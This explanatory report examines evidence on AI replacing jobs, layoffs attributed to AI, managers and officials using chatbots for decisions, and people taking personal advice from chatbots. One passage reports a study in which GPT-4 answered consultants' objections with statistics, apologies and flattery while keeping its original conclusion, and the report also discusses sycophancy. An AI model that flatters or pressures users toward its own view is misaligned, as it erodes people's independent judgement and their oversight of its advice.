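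Suppose 1,000 customers contact an online shop and 700 of them never reach a person. The shop reports that its bot resolved 70% of cases. But 100 of the 700 gave up, 80 phoned a few days later, and 40 left with a wrong answer that they believed. The bot solved the problems of the other 480, or 48% of the 1,000.

Even the correct figure would exaggerate how much work the bot saves, because easy questions take less time. If staff used to spend 5 minutes on each of the 700 simpler cases and 20 minutes on each of the other 300, the total was 9,500 minutes. Staff now spend 6,000 minutes on the harder cases and 800 on the 80 customers who phone back, at 10 minutes each, so their workload has fallen by 28%. A manager who cut staff by 70% would have fewer than half the people the shop needed.

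Klarna reported a fall in repeat inquiries, which is some evidence that fewer customers were coming back with the same problem. It would not reveal customers who gave up or accepted a wrong answer. To find them, a company could ask experienced staff to check a random sample of the bot's conversations, and could track whether the same customers later complained, phoned or closed their accounts.

### How layoffs come to be attributed to AI

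No official statistic records how many Americans lose their jobs to AI. The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reasons the employers give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals. Human Resources Director (2026), in *AI job cuts near 21,000*, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, report the cuts attributed to AI.

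| 2026 | Announced job cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The count of announced job cuts attributed to AI fell 97% between May and October and rose again in November. It swings because it depends on a few large announcements and on what executives choose to say in them; AI's ability to replace people did not change that much. The count can also include cuts that never happen and cuts that are years away. Human Resources Director gives the example of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, which plans to cut 20% to 30% of its product supply jobs by 2030, partly because of AI.

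AI's share of job cuts grew partly because total cuts fell. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers cited AI for 54,694 cuts, under 5% of the total, compared with 21% in 2026. The number of cuts attributed to AI rose by 160%, but the total fell by 41%, and more than half of that fall was in government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025. If the total had stayed the same, AI's share would have risen to only about 12%.

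An employer that announces an "AI layoff" may mean that a model already does the person's work, that it expects a model to do the work later, or that it needs the salary to pay for AI. Only the first is replacement in the strict sense, and the expectation in the second may turn out to be wrong. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, has argued that money for jobs is moving to AI whether or not AI is replacing the people who held them.

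Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, and some have reasons to play it down. Investors may welcome cuts that sound like modernisation and worry about cuts that follow weak sales or years of overhiring. Companies that sell AI can present their own layoffs as proof that it works. But an employer that fears a union dispute, a public backlash or the loss of its remaining staff may prefer to call the cuts "restructuring".

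The count also misses replacement that involves no layoffs. If a company leaves vacancies unfilled, as Klarna and Salesforce did, it has no layoffs to announce. If it sends less work to a contractor, any layoffs happen at the contractor, perhaps in another country. Nobody knows whether the exaggerations or the omissions are larger, so the count can't be used as an upper or lower limit on the jobs lost to AI.

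One way to judge an announcement is to ask which tasks AI has taken over. Challenger's firm and Lightcast, a labour data analysis company, recommend that employers name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Commonwealth Bank named the work, so its union could show that people were still needed to do it.

### 5,000 layoffs a month

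The investment bank Goldman Sachs keeps a similar count. Its economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs found 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month.

In recent years US employers have laid off or dismissed roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, according to surveys by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The average of 5,000 cuts a month attributed to AI would be about 0.3% of that total. About two-thirds of the AI cuts that Challenger has counted since 2023 came in 2026, but even that year's average of about 13,000 a month would be less than 1% of all layoffs. The comparison is rough because Challenger counts announced cuts, while the Bureau counts people who have already left.

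Goldman has also tried to estimate the effect without relying on employers' explanations. As of June 2026, its model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects, Lichtenberg reported. This estimate can include jobs that employers never filled. The bank sees the losses mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. It also found that industries that use more AI tend to have weaker job growth, though this may be because struggling industries turn to AI to save money.

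In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Wilkins (2026) warns against blaming AI for these layoffs, since there is little evidence that it makes workers more productive. That claim is too broad for customer service, where Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured a clear gain, but the argument is stronger for jobs where nobody has measured one.

People who lose their jobs may face lasting harm. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman found displaced workers aged 35 and over were hit hardest and that finding a new job took about five weeks longer. For younger people, the main problem seems to be getting hired in the first place.

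### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month until June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could help with or take over an occupation's tasks. Software development and customer service are among the exposed occupations.

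Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study reports that young people's employment in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs (89 is 19% less than 110). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and the study finds no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap among young workers is compatible with this because the affected group is small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the exposed jobs. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would amount to little more than 1% of all jobs in the sample.

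The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022. Layoff counts would therefore not include most of the change. The drop in hiring could also matter later, because today's junior staff would learn to check AI's work.

Several findings suggest that AI is a cause of the fall in young people's employment. The researchers used Anthropic's data to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks to Claude (automation) from those in which they work through tasks with it (augmentation). Young people's employment fell where automation was common but did not fall similarly where augmentation was common. The link with automation also appeared when the researchers combined three later sets of Anthropic's data. The fall was steepest in the states where people use Claude most.

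Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. One rival explanation is that the US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Their *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) responds that rate rises mostly hurt jobs such as construction, which have little exposure to AI, and that adjusting for the rises hardly changes the gap.

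Education is harder to separate from AI exposure, because exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. The data are not enough to tell which figure is better. The smaller one is better if something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but it understates AI's effect if AI hurts graduates because it is good at what universities teach.

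The pandemic also makes it harder to choose a starting point. Exposed jobs did unusually well in 2020, when office staff could work from home, so some later decline was to be expected. But young workers in exposed jobs were back to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and a return to normal doesn't explain their further fall of roughly 17 points since then.

The size of the gap is the least certain part of the finding, and the 19% should not be applied to the whole American economy. The researchers compared ADP's records with a large national survey for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in ADP's data but only 2 in the survey, and the survey figure is consistent with no gap. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services, and differed most for education, health and public administration. ADP's sample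 contains few small firms, so some young people may have found work at companies it does not cover.

### Danish records

Denmark allows a more direct test because researchers there can link survey answers about AI use to official records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, software development and accounting. The records run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch.

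People who used chatbots earned more than similar people who did not, by about 9% if their employer encouraged it and 4% if it didn't, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT was launched. Their earnings and hours did not change relative to those of non-users after the launch, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The same was true of people who used chatbots daily and of those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

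Employment of early-career staff in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. The workplaces that encouraged chatbots also did not hire fewer people, lose more staff or employ fewer people overall.

The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, came out in 2025. The 2026 update keeps its main result and adds detail on how work changed. Of chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job. About 17% of users at workplaces with AI initiatives had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often to better-paid work, though too few did so to raise average earnings.

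### Why the studies disagree

Both studies find fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, little change in pay and no general collapse in employment. They disagree mainly about whether AI explains the fall among the young, largely because Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compare occupations while Humlum and Vestergaard compare employers.

Suppose two banks in Copenhagen each hire ten graduates a year, and only one encourages its staff to use chatbots. Both then hear that AI will soon be able to do junior analysts' work, and each hires only six. Comparing occupations would show that hiring for jobs exposed to AI had fallen by 40%, while comparing the banks would show that adopting AI had made no difference. Both results would be correct, because expectations about AI would have reduced hiring equally at both banks.

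The same figures would appear if the banks had hired fewer graduates only because the economy was weak. The Danish study is therefore good evidence against the explanation that employers hire fewer young people because their existing staff get more done with chatbots, but weaker evidence against the other explanations. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that their method would understate the effect if firms cut hiring in anticipation of AI. They doubt that effects outside the adopting firms are large, partly because the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark. But a fall in hiring among the youngest workers would barely change that share.

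Timing explains some of the difference. The Danish records stop at the end of 2024, before agents came into wide use, while the American data run for another 18 months, in which the gap grew. But ADP's data already showed a 13-point gap by 2024, so timing can't explain all of it. The Danish survey also asked about chatbots that staff use, so it may miss bots that answer customers in their place.

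Records from 2025 onwards that combined the strengths of both studies could settle much of this. They would show which firms use AI, what they use it for, and the age and occupation of everyone they hire. ADP removes the names of its client firms, so the American researchers cannot check which of them use AI. For now, there is good evidence that employers are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, at least in some industries. AI is a plausible cause, but how much of the decline it explains is unknown.

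### Rehiring and regret

Some employers regret replacing people with AI. In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, a workforce-planning software company, 39% of business leaders said they had made people redundant because of AI. Of those, 55% said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. The percentages deserve caution because Orgvue's product is meant to prevent such mistakes. Some of these leaders may also think they dismissed the wrong people but still believe that AI can do the work.

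Employers that regret replacing staff with AI do not always restore the jobs. Commonwealth Bank restored the same jobs to the same people within weeks, before most of the damage was done. Klarna wanted human support again but tried to provide it through a different kind of job. Other employers may quietly rehire staff or hire a contractor, without mentioning that they had blamed AI for the cut. There is no count of rehired staff, so Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs cannot be adjusted for reversals.

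An employer that only stopped hiring can reverse the cut by hiring again. Reversal is harder for an employer that dismissed its most experienced support staff, because it must find people who know the product and may have nobody left to train new hires.

### The US job market in late 2026

Hiring in the US has stalled, but unemployment remains low. The number of jobs fell by 6,000 in November 2026, although forecasters had expected a rise of 90,000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. The unemployment rate was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

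Employers have planned 678,188 hires so far this year, up 36% from 2025, but Human Resources Director reports that about 72% of these are seasonal. AI is also creating some work directly. Goldman estimates that construction jobs connected with data centres are 319,000 above their normal trend since 2022, more than all the layoffs Goldman attributes to AI. These construction jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few would suit a dismissed support worker or a graduate who hoped to become an analyst.

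An unemployment rate of 4.1% is strong evidence against mass replacement so far, but much weaker evidence about entry-level work. A graduate who cannot find a job in customer support or software and takes a shop job counts as employed, and one who stays at university without looking for work does not count as unemployed.

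## Managers and public officials who use chatbots for analysis and decisions

The executives who decide whether AI can replace their staff also use it in their own work. A manager making a decision can have AI gather the facts, frame the options or choose between them.

Suppose the head of a city's library service has to save £200,000 a year. She hands over fact-gathering when she asks a chatbot to summarise the visitor figures. She hands over the framing of the decision when she asks what she could cut and how the options compare. She hands over the choice itself only if she asks which option is best and follows the answer with little thought of her own.

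### How framing can settle the choice

The chatbot suggests closing the smallest branch, shortening hours everywhere or buying fewer books, and it compares branches by cost per visit. The smallest branch costs £200,000 a year and gets 20,000 visits, or £10 a visit, while the others average £5. The library manager closes it and signs the decision herself. If the chatbot had compared branches by distance to the next library, the same branch might have seemed the last one to close. She also never considers renting out the empty top floor of the central library, because the chatbot didn't suggest it.

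She kept the formal authority to decide, but the list and the measure used to compare the options left her little choice. Framing has less influence on a manager who knows the branches well, already has a view and has time to question the comparison. Deputies and consultants have long framed decisions too, by drawing up shortlists for their bosses.

The manager also frames the problem. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) notes that the quality of a model's recommendations depends heavily on how the prompt describes the problem and its constraints. If she asks "which branch should I close?", she has already ruled out alternatives to closing one.

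### Consultants with a misleading case

In the best-known experiment on this kind of work, from 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in writing prompts. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the results, which the journal *Organization Science* published in March 2026.

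On a product innovation task, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% better. The other task was a brand strategy case that required combining spreadsheet data with hints in interview notes. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the lesson.

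GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews. The consultants who followed it had therefore relied on it to identify which facts mattered. The researchers chose this case because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, so the result shows what can happen when a model is wrong but doesn't measure how often models are wrong in ordinary consulting.

Questioning the model may not help much. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to check GPT-4's advice on which of a company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants pushed back, GPT-4 added statistics, then apologies and flattery, but kept its original conclusion. A sycophantic model therefore doesn't always give in to a user's objections. Defending an answer vigorously isn't a fault in itself, though, since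 a good adviser would also defend a correct answer.

### Newer models

GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 615 questions from 238 business school cases, such as whether a hospital should promote a brilliant doctor who works badly with colleagues. Another model graded the answers against checklists drawn from the instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria. GPT-5.4 met 87.2%, about 23 percentage points more than the OpenAI model of two years earlier.

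Only about half of the answers met every criterion (49.6% for Claude and 47.6% for GPT-5.4). A model can meet most of the criteria and still leave many answers incomplete. If ten answers have five criteria each and the model misses six of the 50, it scores 88%, but if those misses fall in five different answers, only half the answers are complete. A good answer to an open-ended question doesn't need to match the instructor's in every respect, and some of the missing points will be minor, but others could be as important as the hint in the interview notes.

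No managers took part, so this does not replicate the BCG experiment. Stronger models would probably make fewer of GPT-4's mistakes, but people might also catch fewer of those that remain. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's argument that more reliable AI makes it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. A manager who checks a model's work will soon find an error if the model is wrong in one case out of three, but she may check for months and find nothing if it is wrong in one case out of 200.

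### Screening proposals

The best evidence on how a model's advice changes choices comes from a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that runs competitions for social ventures. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3,002 decisions by 228 evaluators who screened 48 real proposals. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a model's recommendation to pass or reject, and some also saw its written reasons.

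Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the choice that the model recommended, and the effect was largest when it recommended rejection. Written reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendation but did not improve their decisions more than the recommendation alone did. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a later version of the study, in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons made evaluators less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong, so they rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

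Written reasons are a form of framing, because an evaluator who reads that a proposal "lacks a clear route to scale" may judge it on that point and look less closely at the rest. The experiment measured quality by the expert panel's opinion, so it can't show whether the rejected ventures would have succeeded. Evaluators who saw only the model's recommendation made better decisions than those who worked alone, so following a model can be sensible.

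MIT Solve has since started using a similar tool. According to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, the tool estimates each application's chance of advancing and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff decide only on the "To Review" applications, so whoever sets the boundaries between the groups controls how many decisions people make.

### Forecasts after asking a chatbot

In an experiment reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their forecast afterward. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse than those of the discussion groups.

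The model's biases could explain part of this. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models' forecasts extend recent trends in share prices too far, are too optimistic overall and give ranges that are too narrow. Nvidia's price had risen steeply, so a model with these biases would push forecasts up. But the executives' experiment compared consulting ChatGPT with consulting colleagues, who may have made each other more cautious. It also tested forecasts for a single well-known share, which is very different from forecasting sales in a business the executive has run for years.

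### Email and meetings

The measured changes in ordinary office work are smaller. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers received Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into its office software. People who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 31%. Their time in meetings and the number of documents for which they were the main editor did not change.

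Dillon and colleagues conclude that people changed habits they could change alone, but not those that required agreement with colleagues. This is some evidence against a rapid transfer of decisions to AI, since many decisions in large firms involve a meeting. But the participants were office workers in general, few of their colleagues had Copilot, and the researchers, most of whom worked for Microsoft, could not see the content of any work. People used Copilot most in video meetings, where it can write the summary. If a manager who missed the meeting relies on that summary, the model's output determines which objections she learns about, and data on her working hours would not show this.

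### What executives say they do

The most reliable survey of executives suggests light use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, with help from central banks in three of the countries. More than two-thirds used AI in a typical week, but the average was only 1.5 hours. In the United States, executives use AI less often than their workers do (Zillman, 2026, *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves*). Hours are a weak measure of influence, though, because asking a chatbot whether to buy a competitor can take less time than using it to polish a speech.

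General Assembly and EZRA, which sell training and coaching, surveyed more than 500 leaders in the United States and the UK and found that 69% used AI to search for information, 68% to summarise documents and 58% to draft emails, compared with 27% for scenario planning (Lagonsin, 2026, *Leaders use AI mainly for routine tasks, survey finds*). The consulting firm Capgemini (2026) surveyed 500 top executives and found that more than half used AI to support or inform strategic decisions. Most of them used it for research, analysis and summaries, and they did not expect it to make decisions on its own soon.

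Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports a survey of 1,342 American managers. The careers website commissioned it from the online polling platform Pollfish in June 2025. About 61% of the managers used AI for decisions about their direct reports. Of these, 78% used it to determine raises, 77% promotions and 64% dismissals. About a fifth of the managers who used AI for these decisions, or roughly 13% of all those surveyed, said they let it make decisions without human input often or all the time.

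These percentages are weak evidence. A manager who uses ChatGPT to look up typical salaries and one who asks it whom to promote could both say that they use it to determine raises. Nearly all the managers also said they would step in if they disagreed with the AI, which implies that many were reading its recommendations. The survey also relied on respondents to say whether they were managers. Yotzov and colleagues warn that in paid online surveys of groups such as executives, as many as 80% of respondents can be impostors. They don't pay respondents in their own American survey, and staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta verify who is answering. The Resume Builder survey shows that some managers probably consult chatbots about pay and dismissal, but it can't establish how many accept the answer unchanged.

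### A minister, two judges and a grant agency

Public bodies have to keep and sometimes publish records, so a few cases show what officials asked.

In March 2025 *New Scientist* published ChatGPT prompts by Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, which it had obtained under freedom of information law. He had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. The question about terms was a request for facts, but the one about businesses came closer to framing the problem, because a list of causes suggests what a policy should address. His department said ChatGPT did not replace advice from officials. The published prompts don't connect the answers to any decision. Freedom of information law gave the public access to his official use of the chatbot but did not limit what he could ask.

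In the United States, two federal judges withdrew error-ridden rulings in July 2025 and later explained in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that their assistants had used AI. A law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order, and an intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for legal research. Each judge was responsible for his ruling, but both said the drafts had been released before the usual checks. Neals's chambers already prohibited the use of generative AI. At the end of July, interim guidance for the federal courts advised against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. Although nobody in either case had asked a model who should win, a ruling's account of the law and the facts largely determines its outcome.

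The third case went furthest. In 2025 staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, reviewed grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. Court filings made public in 2026 show that the staff gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants, asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion, and told it to begin its answer with yes or no. The agency cancelled more than 1,400 grants. By law its chair decides on grants, but scholarly associations argued in a lawsuit that DOGE had in effect made the decision.

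DOGE chose the question, and the model used it to sort the projects. The question left out whether a project was any good, and the words "at all" encouraged a yes for even a slight connection. The case is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot took over an agency's judgement, but better evidence that officials can use one to apply a crude test to hundreds of projects without reading the applications.

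### Whether executives are ceding judgement

Executives report modest use of chatbots, mostly for searching, summaries and drafting, and management tasks make up only 4% of Claude sessions in Anthropic's data. Experiments show that chatbot advice can shift people's judgement, but the researchers arranged for participants to receive the advice and often chose tasks on which the model would do badly. The evidence therefore does not show that executives in general let chatbots make decisions for them.

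Chatbots used mainly for summaries can still influence decisions, because a summary selects facts, and a request for analysis often returns a list of options. Many managers have probably handed over some fact-gathering and a smaller part of the framing of decisions. Nobody has measured how often this changes what they decide.

Better records could show whether a chatbot changed a manager's decision. Prompts show what she wanted from the model, which AI wording in a speech does not, but they don't show what she thought beforehand. She would need to write down her options and provisional choice before opening the chatbot, then keep the prompts, the replies, each draft and the final decision. In the library case, researchers could see whether renting out the top floor was on her first list and whether she dropped it after reading the chatbot's list. They could also count how often managers switched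 to the option the model recommended.

If a manager changes a decision after consulting a chatbot, that doesn't prove the chatbot caused the change, since people also change their minds after more thought. A firm could test this by randomly assigning each decision to discussion with a chatbot, discussion with a colleague or further thought alone. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a laboratory version, in which people playing city managers make a forecast, can receive advice from an AI or a human expert, and then submit a final forecast. In one part, they have to enter a code within a time limit to get the AI's advice, so whether they want the advice can be measured separately from whether they follow it.

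A trial that asked real managers to write down their first view before using a chatbot might underestimate how much they normally let it frame the problem. They would probably rely on the chatbot less than usual because they would already have thought about the problem.

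## People who take personal decisions to chatbots

Outside work, people ask chatbots whether a symptom is serious, how to invest their savings, or what to say to a partner after an argument. Nobody else has to approve these decisions, and few people keep a record of how they reached them.

### How many people ask

Health is the best-measured topic. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults by the polling organisation Pew Research Center, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, such as finding the cause of a symptom or understanding lab results (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). In the same survey, 51% used chatbots for any purpose (Pew Research Center, 2026), so about two-thirds of chatbot users have asked about health. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February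 and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information in the past year.

The share depends on how the question is worded. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), only 20% of adults surveyed in February said they used chatbots for medical advice. Overall chatbot use rose by two percentage points between February and June, so growth explains little of the gap between 20% and 34%. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain her lab results may not think of it as getting medical advice. Frequent use is much rarer. In an October 2025 Pew survey, 7% of adults used chatbots often for health information and 59% never did, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*. But the share who use AI for health information at least monthly reached 29% in KFF's June 2026 poll, up from 17% two years earlier.

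Younger adults turn to chatbots more than older adults do, and the difference is greatest for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives the February figures by age.

| US adults who use chatbots for | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of eight health purposes (June) | 44% | 40% | 32% | 17% |
| Medical advice (February) | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
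| Emotional support or advice (February) | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |

The best figures on financial guidance come from a Gallup poll of 5,075 American adults in spring 2026. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp) reports that 18% of those who had looked for guidance in the past year had asked AI. Three-quarters of adults had looked for guidance, so the share of all adults is 13% or 14%. Morga (2026) also describes the poll, but the headline, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, overstates the result. Younger people used AI far more in both the United States and Canada. Among Americans who looked for guidance, about a quarter of Gen Z and millennials had asked AI, compared with 7% of baby boomers.

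A Lloyds Bank survey produced a much higher figure for the UK, where 56% of adults had used AI to manage their money in the past year, according to FStech's *28m UK adults turn to AI to help manage money*. But only one person in six used ChatGPT, the most popular AI platform, so the 56% probably includes much more than asking a chatbot for advice.

The law reform charity JUSTICE and university researchers surveyed 3,287 people in the UK for *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the past two years, 16.3% had asked a chatbot about it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64, although the two groups were about equally likely to have had a dispute. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, whose members may be more willing than most people to try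 a chatbot.

Questions about relationships are harder to count because surveys often combine them with companionship and mental health. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of American internet users had used AI for social or emotional purposes. About half of that group, or about 14% of all internet users, use it for advice on difficult situations with other people. In the UK, 18% of people have asked AI for advice on personal problems, according to Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reports that nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland have discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

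*One in five Singaporean seek personal advice from AI chatbots* (Ngo, 2026) reports a survey in which 64% of Singapore residents used chatbots, 21.6% asked them about personal matters and 18.7% asked about jobs or careers. The last two figures must be shares of chatbot users, because 81.2% said they used chatbots to search for information, more than the 64% who used them at all. About 14% of all residents had therefore asked for personal advice and 12% for career advice. The surveys from different countries use different questions, so they can't show which country relies on chatbots most.

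### Shares of people and shares of messages

Personal advice looks much rarer in the AI companies' records. In the study of ChatGPT by Chatterji and colleagues, for example, only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. The share of users who sent such messages could be much larger, though.

Suppose 1,000 people each send a chatbot 200 messages a month, mostly about work, recipes and homework. One month, 200 of them each send 20 messages about a problem with a partner or a parent. A survey at the end of the month would find that 20% of users had asked for relationship advice. The company's records would show 4,000 such messages out of 200,000, or 2%.

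The survey figure better indicates how many people chatbots could influence, and the share of messages shows what people mostly use them for, but neither measures how much the advice mattered.

The companies' categories can also leave out personal decisions. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) describes how a model sorted about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. The study covered emotional and interpersonal conversations, so it excluded requests for medical information, as well as writing tasks such as cover letters. The results would probably have left out a user who asked whether to see a doctor about a lump, though Pew's survey would count her as a health user. Anthropic found that its results were not due to a few heavy users, since no category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample.

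### How often people follow the advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether people act on a chatbot's personal advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people from a representative UK sample talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as their topic and were then randomly assigned to one of nine groups. Eight groups discussed a personal problem, and the model's instructions differed between them on safety, how practical its advice should be, and whether to use the participant's personal details. The ninth group talked about hobbies.

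Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice. In the hobby group, which had received fewer suggestions, 59.5% said they had done so. Giving the model personal details raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other instructions made no clear difference. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

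These figures do not show that three-quarters of people delegated a decision, since they may have weighed the advice first or already planned to do the same thing. The high figure for hobbies suggests that people readily report following advice when it is easy to follow. The figures also depend on what participants remembered and were willing to report. The researchers told participants to treat the advice with caution, so they may have followed it less than they would at home.

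Following the advice did not improve people's well-being more than chatting about hobbies did. People who discussed a personal problem reported lower well-being immediately afterward than the hobby group, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. In both groups, people who followed the advice they received reported larger improvements than people who ignored it. Perhaps people who are ready to make a change are more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

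Participants had only one 20-minute conversation, and two or three weeks is too short to judge a change of career. The trial also had no group that talked to nobody, so it cannot show whether the advice was better than none. It does give some reassurance about safety, since a filter checked every reply before participants saw it and only 0.09% were potentially harmful. The participants were members of the general public with mostly everyday problems, so the rate could be higher among people in a crisis.

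*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a more recent trial from Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot every day for five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had information from a survey the person had filled in, and the third group's had neither. Over the five days, people in all three groups became slightly more willing to take the chatbot's advice and rated it as more competent. The groups with personalised chatbots were less willing to take advice on the first day, possibly because they found it presumptuous for a chatbot to claim to know them.

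### Distrust and second opinions

People are more sceptical of chatbots than the trial by Luettgau and colleagues might suggest. In the Gallup poll, about three in ten American adults had at least some confidence in AI's expertise on money, including 3% who had a great deal, while 79% had at least some confidence in financial advisers. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount for health information, compared with 18% of those who had not used it. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it.

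Americans under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older Americans do, but many are wary of them. According to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* (2026), 49% of Americans under 30 think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 23% think they do more to help.

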